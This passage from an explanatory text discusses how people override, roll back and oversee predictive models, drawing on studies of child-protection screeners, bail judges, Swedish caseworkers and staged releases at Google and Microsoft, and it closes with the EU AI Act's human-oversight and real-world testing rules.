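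The later paper also reports that the researchers could partly predict the size of the error from the features of a case. A family with a long history in the county's records, for instance, had more information that the fault could turn into zeros, and may also have been at higher risk than even the correct score suggested. The workers may have been responding to that extra risk rather than to the error. Either way, they made good use of information other than the displayed score.

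They may have done less well with labels that appeared by mistake. In the earlier figures, they screened in 57% of wrongly labelled reports and 66% of all labelled ones, which suggests some discernment, but a test for automation bias should compare wrongly labelled reports with similar unlabelled ones. In the later analysis, the wrongly labelled reports were more likely to be screened in than similar unlabelled ones, and less likely to lead to services. De-Arteaga and colleagues call this only a hint of automation bias, because there were just 41 such reports and the differences did not meet the paper's strict standard of significance. With 41 reports, the margin of error on a percentage near 50% is about 15 points, so if the first paper's 57% comes from a similar number, its difference from 66% could also be due to chance.

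The approval rule could explain why workers corrected low scores more reliably than wrong labels. A worker can investigate a low-scoring report without asking anyone, but has to convince a supervisor to close a labelled one. Judges in Maryland showed the opposite pattern in a 2012 study by Bushway and others, cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues. When clerical errors made the sentencing recommendation for a violent offence too low, judges became more lenient, but they tended to discount recommendations that were too high. People don't seem to be generally better at noticing errors in one direction than in the other.

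Besides the workers' experience and their access to the county's data, the tool's display, which showed a score without listing its inputs, may have mattered. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that such a list might have exposed the fault, but it might also have led workers not to open the original records.

The workers' discretion also reduced racial differences. If the county had followed the displayed scores alone and screened in the same share of reports, it would have screened in 66% of those involving Black children and 51% of the rest, a gap of 15 percentage points. With workers deciding, the gap was 9 points, the same as before the tool. None of this shows that children were safer, because an offer of services is itself a decision by the county, and only a randomised trial like the one later run in child protection can measure safety directly.

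### Bail judges and outcomes nobody sees

Overrides look much worse in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which studied 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report that scored the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

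Evaluating these overrides is difficult because a detained defendant can't miss court or commit a new crime outside jail. If a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns which of them was right. This makes a simple comparison useless, because the estimated share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranges from 0% to 98%, depending on whether we assume that all detained defendants would have behaved well or that all would have misbehaved.

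Angelova and colleagues solved this using the court's rota, which assigned judges almost at random to defendants arrested at the same time and place, so different judges saw similar defendants. Suppose one judge releases 80% of her defendants, and 18% of those released then miss court or are arrested again. The fair comparison is with an algorithm that also releases 80%, choosing the defendants with the lowest scores, so that neither gains an advantage by being stricter or more lenient.

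The researchers then estimate the rate of misconduct if everyone in that low-score group were released, using all the judges' decisions about the group. Suppose that judges who released 80% of it saw misconduct by 14% of those released, and judges who released 90% saw 15%. A straight line through these points reaches 16% at full release, so the algorithm's choices would have led to a rate of 16%. The judge's choices led to 18%, so her overrides made the result 2 percentage points worse. The method relies on extending the line correctly, but in the real data many judges released nearly everyone in the low-score groups, so the line usually didn't have to be extended far.

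On average, the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher under the judges' decisions than under the algorithm's at the same release rate. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges chose their overrides no better than if they had flipped a coin.

By law, these judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, but they may have cared about other things too. The results were similar for missed court dates, new crimes and violent crimes taken separately, and they held within groups of defendants defined by race, age and the seriousness of the charge. These checks make it less likely that the judges were successfully pursuing some other aim.

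The court can't easily use this finding to let only the best judges override. The estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to show who belongs to the best 10%, even though the overall share is reliable. Counting overrides wouldn't help either, because the better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar in the data.

The better judges differed from the worse ones in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also reacted to irrelevant events. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary by NBER, the research bureau that issued the paper, charts release rates after a judge heard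 the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. The worse judges' release rate for other defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points over the following work periods, while the better judges' rate showed no such fall.

The judges' poor record is compatible with the call workers' good one. The call workers were correcting a tool with faulty inputs, which is easier than improving on a tool that works. They had also listened to the caller, whereas the judges usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes. Most of what the judges knew was in that report, and the algorithm had used much of the same information.

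### Knowledge the model lacks

An override can also reflect a goal that the model wasn't built to serve. Sweden's public employment service uses a model to recommend which jobseekers should receive help, such as coaching or training, and which should look for work by themselves. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) applied the bail study's method to caseworkers' overrides. If help goes to the people who need it most, those left to search alone should be likely to find work without it. The employment rate in that group was 1.3 percentage points lower under the caseworkers' choices than it would have been under the model's. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the model.

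Poor prediction doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. When caseworkers recorded that they had withheld help because a jobseeker had good prospects, their choices were better than random. Rambjer concludes that other goals drove many of the overrides. The model recommended help for immigrants more often than their job prospects justified, and caseworkers partly offset this by giving more help to people born in Sweden. But employment fell among people born in Sweden and did not change among immigrants.

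Businesses have had mixed results too. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment on how letting merchants in the automotive industry override a data-driven tool affected profits. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, Kesavan and Kushwaha concluded that organisations should reconsider how much power managers have to override such tools, although the effect may differ between kinds of cases. Other research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues suggests that overrides can help when employees draw on their own knowledge. Store managers may know what it costs to handle a product in the shop, which an ordering system leaves out, and salespeople may know why an unusual order deserves its own price.

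An experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency shows what an organisation can lose when it removes this kind of discretion (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026, *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*). Managers there had always decided which legal analyst handled each case against a company. In the experiment, an algorithm assigned cases to 56 randomly chosen analysts, while managers continued to assign them to 39 others. The algorithm took account of each case's complexity and deadline and gave the analysts similar workloads.

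Analysts with the algorithm's lists completed about 5 percentage points fewer of their cases on time. The average for all 1,405 cases was 40%. This result is only suggestive, because it is significant only at the 10% level, and without adjustments for differences between cases and analysts the gap is 4.3 points and not significant.

The most likely reason for a loss is that managers knew their staff. When managers assigned the work, a case given to an experienced analyst was 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than one given to a less experienced colleague. Under the algorithm, the difference was only 3 points. The algorithm could hardly have done better for many of the analysts, because the agency ran it before hiring 34 of the people for whom it drew up lists. Ferreira and Cermeño León attribute most of the loss to complex cases that no longer went to experienced analysts. The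 evidence for this explanation is weaker, because the difference between complex and simple cases is also significant only at the 10% level, and another test in the paper found no significant difference.

The algorithm also suggested completion dates, which the agency displayed as advice for randomly chosen cases. Displaying them raised timely completion by about 4 percentage points, again significant at the 10% level. The benefit appeared mainly among analysts whose managers had assigned their cases, though the difference in benefit between these analysts and the others was not significant.

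The agency didn't test a version in which managers could override the algorithm's lists, so the experiment can't show that overrides would have prevented the loss. The managers also had fewer analysts to think about than usual, which may have improved their assignments. Still, the Peruvian managers had relevant knowledge from working with the people concerned, an advantage that most of the bail judges lacked.

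### Making overrides harder

An organisation can let users override a prediction but require some effort, such as a written reason or a second person's approval. Suppose the nurse on the example ward wants to dismiss 60 alerts, of which 10 are real, and the charge nurse reviews each dismissal. She sends the nurse back to 20 of the patients, including 8 of the 10 who are deteriorating. The remaining 40 dismissals include two real alerts, so the ward gains 40 − 22 = 18 units instead of losing 50. If each review takes a tenth of the effort of answering a false alert, the reviews use 6 units, which leaves a net gain of 12. But if the charge nurse approves everything without looking, the ward still loses the 50 units, plus the effort spent on the reviews.

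Extra steps make one choice harder than the other, so they should be required for the choice that would do more harm if it were wrong. On the ward, a nurse should have to give a reason before dismissing an alert, but not before calling for help when there is no alert. Allegheny County's approval rule follows the same logic if missing an endangered child is much worse than an unnecessary investigation. Unnecessary investigations also harm families, however, and the 41 wrongly labelled reports suggest that the rule may cause some.

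Requiring a second person's approval doesn't guarantee that overrides are balanced. In the city with the bail judges, the officers who prepare the reports can recommend departing from the algorithm in specific situations if a supervisor agrees. According to Angelova and colleagues, the officers did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention.

Written reasons also let an organisation check different kinds of overrides separately, as Rambjer did in Sweden. Free-text reasons are hard to count, so a hospital might offer a short list, such as "reading is wrong", "team already treating the patient" and "patient looks well". The nurse should also be able to add what she saw, since no list will cover every fault.

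Outside pressure can make people follow an algorithm more often without making them better at knowing when to follow it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who faced competitive elections. Just before an election, these judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

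### Control as a remedy for algorithm aversion

People may refuse to use a model if its predictions are too hard to override. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) attributed algorithm aversion to people losing confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) then tested whether giving people some control would reduce their aversion to algorithms. In the first of three studies, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted the percentile ranks of 20 high-school students on a mathematics test. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy. Everyone learned that a statistical model was available and that its predictions were wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average.

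One group had to choose between using the model's predictions unchanged and relying entirely on their own. A second group, if they chose to use the model, could adjust each of its predictions by up to 10 percentiles. A third could replace 10 of the 20 predictions with any number. The last group didn't have to choose, and saw each of the model's predictions before entering their own.

People were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could change its predictions, and they were more accurate as a result. In the second study, the amount of control made little difference to their choice. In the third, people who could make changes were more satisfied with the process, more likely to think the model was better than they were, and more likely to choose it again. After feedback on their results, those with limits on their changes also made more accurate predictions than those without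 limits.

Letting people adjust a model's predictions helps by getting them to use the model. The adjustments themselves can make forecasts worse, as they did in several earlier studies that Dietvorst and colleagues cite. Limiting the size of the adjustments keeps that damage small. If the model predicts the 60th percentile and the user can move it by up to 10 points, the final answer must be between the 50th and 70th percentiles, however poor her judgement.

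Limiting the size of an override works best for forecasts with many small errors, such as predictions of sales or test results, and is less suitable when an input can be badly wrong. The call workers in Allegheny County had scores that were more than 12 points too low, and a limit of two or three points would have stopped them from correcting these. In the earlier example of the missing lactate result, the ward model gave the man in bed 12 a risk of 38% when the correct figure was 73%. A nurse who could add only 10 points would have left it 25 points too low. For single decisions about people, it seems better to allow a full override and ask for a reason than to limit its size.

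### Checking whether overrides pay

A hospital can check nurses' decisions to dismiss alerts more easily than a court can check judges' decisions to detain defendants. When a nurse dismisses an alert, the patient stays on the ward, and the staff usually find out whether he deteriorates. Alerts that staff respond to are harder to assess, because the response may have changed the outcome, but applying the 1-in-11 rule requires only the dismissed ones.

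If 5 of 60 dismissed alerts turn out to be real, the observed share is 8%, just below the limit of 1 in 11, but with so few dismissals the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 18%. If the true share were 5%, the hospital would need about 110 dismissals before the whole margin of error fell below the limit. A single nurse might take years to dismiss that many alerts, so the hospital can assess a ward's overrides together, or all those with the same recorded reason, long before it can assess one person's.

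Grouping overrides by reason also shows which ones the hospital should make unnecessary. Suppose nurses dismiss 40 alerts because one type of monitor reports false breathing rates, and all 40 patients stay well. The nurses were right each time, but they shouldn't have to keep correcting the same fault by hand, and a colleague new to the ward may not recognise it. The hospital should repair the data feed or, if it can't do so quickly, stop using the model for patients on that monitor.

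## Limited release and rollback

An override corrects a single prediction. The organisation must also be able to withdraw the model, in case a data feed sends wrong readings for dozens of patients or a new version makes more mistakes than the old one. Withdrawal does little for people the model has already affected, so it is safer to start with a small share of cases, sites or users.

### Four kinds of rollback

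"Rollback" can mean undoing one action, restoring an earlier version of the model, returning to work without a model, or repairing the harm. How much each achieves depends on the decision. Suppose a program predicts that a new index will speed up a company's database and creates it, but the index makes the database slower. Like the index of a book, a database index lets the database find an entry without reading everything. Now suppose a hospital model wrongly gives a patient a low risk of complications, and his doctor sends him home too early.

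| Kind of rollback | Database index | Discharged patient |
|---|---|---|
| Undo the action | Delete the index | Call the patient back |
| Restore the earlier version | The old version recommends the next indexes | The old version scores the next patients |
| Work without a model | An administrator chooses the indexes | Doctors decide on discharge without a score |
| Repair the harm | Compensate customers whose orders failed | Treat the complication and check on others discharged with similar scores |

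Deleting the index returns the database to its earlier state but does not recover the orders that failed while the index was in place. The patient can come back to the hospital, but he has already spent two days without treatment.

Restoring an earlier version of a model, or working without one, protects only future cases. If a hospital switches off a faulty model at noon, staff still have to find the patients discharged that morning. To do that, they need a log of which version scored each patient. Without one, the hospital may have to review everyone it has discharged since introducing the model.

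The earlier version may also have stopped working by the time the hospital needs it, perhaps because new monitors send their readings in a different format. The hospital can check for this by running the old version in shadow operation for a while after each update.

### Choosing the cases and the comparison group

A company that handles millions of requests can release a model to a random 1% of them. Choosing patients at random within a hospital ward could mislead the nurses. If the model scores only three of a nurse's six patients, she could easily take the lack of an alert as a sign of low risk in a patient the model never scored. It is safer to release the model to a whole ward, preferably an ordinary one, since results from the most enthusiastic ward may not apply elsewhere.

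The hospital also needs to compare the wards using the model with similar wards that don't use it, over the same period. Comparing a ward's January with its previous August would mix the effect of the model with the effect of winter.

Google used both kinds of comparison when it introduced the model described in *LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) into Borg, the program that assigns customers' virtual machines to physical computers, or hosts. The model predicts how long each virtual machine will run, so Borg can put machines that are expected to finish at similar times on the same host. This leaves more hosts empty and available for large jobs or maintenance. Google built the model into Borg itself instead of running it on separate servers, so each ordinary software release includes the model and the canary stage tests the two together. Google could update the model weekly this way,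 although its accuracy was still high after a month.

Engineers piloted the new scheduling method in waves. They first applied it to half the hosts in each of three groups, called pools, and left the other half unchanged. The share of empty hosts rose by 2.3, 2.7 and 9.2 percentage points. The engineers then applied the method to whole pools, partly because they could measure the spare capacity too fragmented to use only across a whole pool. With no untreated half for comparison, they estimated statistically what would have happened without the change. In one pool, they estimated that the share of empty hosts rose by 4.9 points, though the confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 9.2. After these pilots, Google applied the method to an entire product line, where the share of empty hosts rose by about 4 points.

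Comparing wards within a hospital has a similar limit, because they often share a rapid response team. If extra alerts on the pilot ward keep the team busy, patients on the comparison wards may wait longer, which would make the model look better than it is. The hospital should therefore track response times on all the wards.

Google also limited the predictions' influence. In the version it piloted, Borg used them only to choose between hosts that scored equally on more important criteria. Another version gave the predictions more influence, but the paper's results for it come from simulations. In those, it increased empty hosts by 6.5 points, compared with 6.1 for the piloted version. A hospital could likewise begin by using scores only to decide which of several equally urgent patients a nurse sees first.

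Wrong predictions were relatively easy to correct at Google, although they could accumulate. Ling and colleagues describe a model that mistakes a long-running machine for a short one 1% of the time. If Borg puts 70 supposedly short-lived machines on one host, there is a better than even chance that at least one will stay for months and keep the host from emptying. Google's model therefore keeps updating its prediction while a machine runs. Borg can also move a running machine to another host, with an interruption of seconds. A hospital can update a patient's score every hour too, but an update made after the patient has gone home is too late to prevent the discharge.

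### How many people a bad release reaches

Suppose an organisation makes 10,000 decisions a day and a new model raises the error rate from 2% to 5%, or three extra errors per 100 decisions. If outcomes take 30 days to appear, as they do for a model that predicts readmission within that time, the number of extra errors before the first outcome arrives is:

decisions a day × share released × increase in error rate × days of delay

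| Release | Decisions a day with the model | Extra errors a day | Extra errors in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of decisions | 500 | 15 | 450 |
| All decisions | 10,000 | 300 | 9,000 |

The small release prevents 8,550 errors, far more than a quick rollback after the first outcomes could. But 450 people still experience an extra error before anyone has evidence of a problem.

Most of those errors happen because the model stays on while the team waits for outcomes. Among one day's 500 decisions, the team would expect 10 errors at the old rate and 25 at the new one. If it ended the release at 20 or more errors, it would catch the worse model about 87% of the time and reject a model no worse than the old one only about 0.3% of the time, so one day of decisions is nearly enough. The team could use the model for a day, then switch it off and wait 30 days for the outcomes. This would reduce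 the expected number of extra errors from 450 to 15, but if the model were an improvement, people would go without its benefits for a month. The pause makes most sense when errors cause serious harm that takes a long time to show.

Some faults show up sooner. The Toronto kidney model classified every kidney as obstructed, so counting its positive results would have exposed the problem on the first day, long before any child had surgery. Teams can also watch for missing inputs and a sudden rise in overrides. But a model that flags the usual number of people slightly less accurately may show no early sign of a fault.

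The example ward has too few patients for a 5% release. The ward sees 1,000 patients a year, so the release would include 50, of whom about five would deteriorate. If the model's sensitivity fell from 80% to 60%, it would catch three of the five instead of four, and nobody could tell that difference from chance. A hospital therefore has to release the model to larger groups and rely more on what the hospital learned in shadow operation.

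### Deciding when to stop

The team should write down its stopping thresholds before the release, as it does with the criteria for a silent trial. It should also consider how often it will check them. If a threshold has a 0.3% chance of a false alarm each day, the chance of at least one in 100 days is 26%. The team can set a threshold that is harder to trigger, or it can pause the release at the first alarm and investigate before deciding whether to abandon the model.

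Microsoft has automated this process for database indexes. Its online service Azure SQL Database recommends a new index and, if the customer agrees to automatic changes, creates it when the database isn't busy. The service then compares performance with and without the index for 30 minutes to 72 hours, depending on how often the affected queries run. If performance gets worse at any point, the service deletes the index immediately. It also deletes an index that brings no significant improvement, whereas many organisations keep a new system until someone shows that it does harm.

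According to Das, Grbic and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database*, the service had by then been available for more than two years, recommended indexes for every database in it and had significantly improved the performance of hundreds of thousands of them.

Some of the changes made by Microsoft's tuning service slow databases down for a time, although its documentation calls the operations "fully safe". *Understanding and Detecting Query Performance Regression in Practical Index Tuning* (Wu, Dutt and colleagues, 2025) reports that the service had to delete about 11% of the indexes it created because they made queries slower. The usual cause is a bad estimate. Before the database runs a query, it estimates how much work each possible method will take, and a new index can cause it to underestimate the work for a slow method.

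In Wu and colleagues' own tests on 14 sets of queries, adding the recommended indexes reduced the total running time of 724 queries from 5.4 hours to 2.9, but 46 queries became significantly slower. A stopping threshold based only on total or average time would have missed them. A ward model could likewise improve results overall while doing worse for patients recovering from surgery, so the hospital needs separate thresholds for groups it has reason to worry about.

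A team also has to decide how much evidence justifies a reversal. Microsoft lowered its requirement for a related feature, which returns a query to its previous method when a new one is slower. The feature used to wait for 15 runs of the new method, but the revised version can begin comparing the two after three. It uses Welch's t-test, which checks whether two averages differ and allows one set of measurements to vary more than the other. Waiting for more runs would give a more reliable answer, but a mistaken reversal does little harm here because the database can try the new method again later.

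The protection covers only changes made through the service. If an administrator applies a recommended index by typing the database command herself, the service does not automatically check or reverse the change. *Automatic Index Management in Azure SQL Database* (2018) notes that pressing "Apply" on the service's website does trigger both. A hospital could have the same gap if doctors copied risk scores into their own spreadsheets and kept using them after the hospital had withdrawn the model.

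Automatic stops aren't enough for the ward model, because some faults are obvious only to the people who use it. If it starts raising false alerts for every patient at three on a Sunday morning, the charge nurse should be able to switch it off for her ward without phoning anyone, whether or not the law requires it. Restarting it is less urgent and can wait until the clinical and technical leads agree. When the model is off, the screen has to show this clearly, or nurses may take the lack of alerts to mean that their patients are at low risk.

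### When a more accurate version makes decisions worse

Suppose the ward model misses 20 of 100 deteriorating patients, and staff entered the vital signs of all 20 late. The nurses have learned this pattern, so they check such patients themselves and catch 15 of the 20, and the ward misses five. A new version misses only 12 patients, but all 12 are recovering from surgery, a group for which the old version worked well. The nurses still trust the model with these patients and catch only two of the 12. The ward now misses ten patients instead of five, even though the model's sensitivity has risen from 80% to 88%.

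*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* defines a compatibility score for such updates:

C = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

The old version caught 80 of the deteriorating patients. The new one misses 12 of those, so C for these patients is 68/80, or 0.85. A score of 1 would mean that the update introduced no new errors.

The paper tested the effect of updates in the assembly-line game described earlier, in which online workers had to learn when to accept the verdicts of an AI called Marvin. Workers judged 150 objects, and halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For one group, the update only removed errors. For example, Marvin went from being wrong about all blue squares to being wrong only about small ones. Those workers did better after the update. For another group, Marvin began to misjudge objects it had previously got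 right, and these workers did worse than they would have without the update. Marvin's errors after the update followed equally complex patterns in both groups, so complexity alone can't explain the difference.

A worker who accepted all of Marvin's verdicts would have earned nothing on average before the update and about one cent per object after it, so the workers' loss seems to have come from acting on what they had learned about the old version. Their performance settled again as they learned the new pattern, but a nurse sees far fewer cases and could take months to do the same.

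The paper also measured compatibility between old and new versions of ordinary machine-learning models that predicted reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. The researchers trained each old version on 200 examples and each new one on 5,000. The new versions ranked cases better, but compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score was for a model of hospital deaths whose AUROC had risen from 0.68 to 0.77.

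These scores probably make the problem look worse than it would be for a hospital updating a good model. If the old version were right in 80% of cases, a score of 0.40 would mean that the new one was wrong in at least 48% of all cases (0.6 × 0.8), and no hospital would adopt it. A score that low is possible only if the old version is weak or the new one is worse at the chosen threshold. A version trained on 200 examples is likely to be weak.

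Developers can trade some accuracy for compatibility by changing how they train the new version. Ordinary training minimises a loss L, a number that grows with the model's errors. The paper adds a penalty D, which counts the new version's loss only on cases the old one got right:

total loss = L + λD

A larger λ penalizes new errors more heavily. In the paper's experiments, compatibility could often rise considerably with little loss of performance, but getting close to full compatibility reduced performance more. The paper also reports training the new version to imitate the old one, but this encourages the new version to copy the old one's mistakes.

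Later work uses the term "negative flip" for a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) cites research that found a significant number of these flips even between models that differed only in the random starting values used in training. It also describes a second measure, the share of the new version's errors that the old one made too. In the ward example, the compatibility score of 0.85 looks fairly good, but this share is zero because all 12 missed patients are new errors. A hospital should therefore look at both figures.

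Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, reduced negative flips by mixing the parameters of the old and new versions. In their experiments, this kept the new version's gain in accuracy. *MUSCLE* (2024) found the same problem in language models, with negative flips in more than 60% of cases for some combinations of update and task. Flips were more common when the update brought a smaller improvement. Some of the high figures come from summarising text, where even a slightly lower score counts as a flip, so they don't mean that the new summaries were bad.

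Both measures above require a threshold that divides predictions into right and wrong, but many clinical models rank patients by risk. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) introduces a compatibility measure for rankings and a method for training models to improve it. On stored hospital records, the method raised compatibility by 0.019 (confidence interval 0.005 to 0.035), while the model continued to separate high-risk from low-risk patients well. Finding out whether such a small gain affects clinicians' decisions would require a trial with them.

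### Whether users notice an update

A hospital can't assume that its nurses will notice when a model has changed. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 online participants to identify people in American Civil War photographs using face recognition. Each participant did eight searches, each with either an old or a new model chosen at random. The old model returned 378 possible matches on average and the new one 20. After each search, participants said whether the model was the same as in the previous search.

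They correctly judged whether the model had changed 49% of the time, no better than guessing. They reported a change 57% of the time when the model had changed and 62% of the time when it hadn't. They still rated the new model as more accurate without knowing which one they were using, so they had some sense of its quality. Most searches used a new photograph, which made it hard to separate a change in the model from a change in the task. Nurses who have worked with one model for a year might do better, but they also see different patients every day.

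Users may also keep trusting a model that has become worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites one study in which this often happened after an update, and another in which just telling users that a model had changed helped restore their trust after failures. Restoring trust does little good if users still don't know where the new version fails. Before releasing the update, the hospital could instead replay about 20 past cases on which the two versions disagree, including some negative flips.

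Restoring the old version is also an update and can surprise users in the same way. In the ward example, the new version catches 88 deteriorating patients and the old one catches only 68 of them, so compatibility is 0.77 for going back, compared with 0.85 for going forward. If nurses have used the new version long enough to stop checking patients with late vital signs, the hospital has to remind them to resume those checks.

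### A staged upgrade in simulation

In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a complete upgrade process on simulated robots that handle objects. Each new version of a robot's skill first had to pass four checks: whether other software could still call it, whether the existing safety rules still constrained it, whether its behaviour had become unsafe, and whether the robot could still recover or return to the old version. The new version then went through isolated tests and shadow operation before it took control, and monitoring continued afterwards.

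The experiment covered six rounds of upgrades for each of 15 random starting points. Robots that immediately installed every new version completed 72.9% of their tasks, compared with 67.4% for those that used the staged process. But by the last round, 60% of the immediate installations were unsafe, while the staged process had let through no unsafe versions. Even if all 90 rounds were independent, finding no unsafe versions would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% per round.

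Shadow operation found faults that the isolated tests had missed. According to the paper's abstract, it "reveals 40% of upgrade regressions invisible to sandbox evaluation alone". This could mean that 40% of all the faults appeared only in shadow operation, or that shadow operation found 40% of the faults the isolated tests had missed and left the other 60% undetected.

Because researchers know every fault they built into a simulation, they can count how many a process catches and how many it misses. They can't learn from the simulation how common such faults are in real robots, still less how a nurse would respond to an upgrade. The rollback result is still a useful warning, because rollback succeeded in only 79.8% of the cases in which a robot's behaviour changed after an upgrade, even though no patient or customer was involved.

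### Returning to work without the model

A hospital may no longer have enough staff to work without its model. Suppose nurses used to check every patient six times a day, but now check patients with low scores only three times. On a ward with 24 such patients and ten minutes per check, switching off the model would add 12 hours of nursing work a day (24 × 3 × 10 minutes). If the hospital has already cut posts, this could leave patients less safe than keeping a moderately faulty model, which would give managers a strong reason to keep it running.

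Skills can disappear as well. The call workers in Allegheny County who corrected faulty scores had learned their job before the tool arrived. If a fifth of a ward's nurses leave each year and newcomers replace them, about half of the original nurses will remain after three years and a third after five. Their replacements may never have had to judge without a score which patients need watching.

The hospital can rehearse switching off the model to find out whether it could still manage without it. Once a month, a ward could work one shift without the model's alerts, with extra staff on duty. The model would keep running in shadow operation, and a clinician outside the ward could review the hidden alerts, as in a silent trial. The hospital would measure how long it took to switch off the alerts, whether the nurses completed all their checks and how many deteriorating patients they found without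 help. If the nurses fell behind even with extra staff, the hospital would have to restore some posts or training before it could treat switching off the model as safe.

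## Legal duties of human oversight and the argument behind them

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee, override and stop them. A hospital that can safely switch off its model already does part of what the Act will soon demand. American and Australian rules have similar aims. Such rules rely on the idea that human control makes an imperfect model acceptable, which is true only under certain conditions.

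### What Article 14 requires

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts its own name on it, from the deployer, which uses it. A hospital that builds its own ward model is both. A system can count as high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, as it does for some uses in policing, courts and public benefits. It can also qualify because it belongs to a product, such as a medical device, that a law in Annex I covers and that needs an outside assessment.

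The European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the text as of July 2026, lists five things overseers must be able to do, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate".

| What the overseer must be able to do | On the example ward |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | The nurse knows that the model does worse when vital signs arrive late |
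| Stay aware of automation bias | She knows that a high score may sway her against what she sees |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that an alert means a 47% chance of deterioration |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She dismisses the alert for the man in bed 12 |
| Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | The charge nurse switches the model off for her ward |

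Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but sets no figure for the share of errors that overseers must catch. The duty concerning automation bias is especially easy to meet formally without preventing the bias. A provider could print a warning in the manual, and a nurse who had read it might still follow a high score when the evidence at the bedside contradicts it. Effective oversight also depends heavily on the deployer, which decides how many patients the nurse looks after. Article 26 therefore requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

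The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately. If each of them misses 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, only 4% get past both, compared with 20% if the second person just agrees with the first. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, although a false match can do a great deal of harm in these areas.

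### When the duties begin

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties for the uses in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for the products in Annex I to 2 August 2028. Its preamble gives the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities as the reason. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both new dates.

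Many models will stay outside the rules for longer. A company that sells a ward model before August 2028 can keep selling it afterwards without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Companies selling to other customers therefore have a reason to put off redesigning an old model, even if the new design would be easier to oversee.

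The duties for medical devices may also shrink. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit the Act's requirements because other laws covering a product already give equal protection. The requirements it can limit include Article 14.

The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that people who work with AI understood it sufficiently. Now they must take measures to support that understanding, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The preamble cites the burden on smaller firms. Organisations still have a separate duty to give overseers of high-risk systems the necessary competence, so the change matters most for models that don't count as high-risk.

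### Testing before a system reaches the market

Article 60 sets requirements for providers that test a high-risk system in real-world conditions before putting it on the market. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, shows that the Omnibus extended Article 60 from the uses in Annex III to products such as medical devices. Those products' own rules on testing still apply.

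The provider first sends a testing plan to the national authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the provider can treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. The provider must usually register the test and obtain informed consent from the people on whom it tests the system. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask for their data to be deleted. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to disregard and effectively reverse the system's outputs. After a serious incident, the provider must immediately reduce the danger, or suspend or end the test. It also needs a procedure for promptly recalling the system.

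A test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why. This limits what the provider can learn from one site. In six months, the example ward would treat about 500 patients, of whom 50 would deteriorate, so the margin of error on a sensitivity of 80% would be 11 percentage points. A full year would reduce it to 8. To reach the 5 points calculated earlier, the provider would need about five such wards for six months. The time limit is poorly suited to a model like the one for homelessness, whose outcomes take a year to appear.

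Requiring consent can also distort the results. A newly confused patient may be unable to give it, and confusion is one of the signs the ward model should help nurses act on. If the test leaves these patients out, the provider will learn less about how the model performs for some of the patients who need it most.

Article 60 covers real-world tests that providers run before a model enters the market, but it doesn't oblige anyone to run one. It doesn't cover a hospital's own silent trial of a model already on the market. Local tests like those that exposed the faults in Toronto and at Stanford would still depend largely on a hospital's own initiative.

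### American and Australian rules

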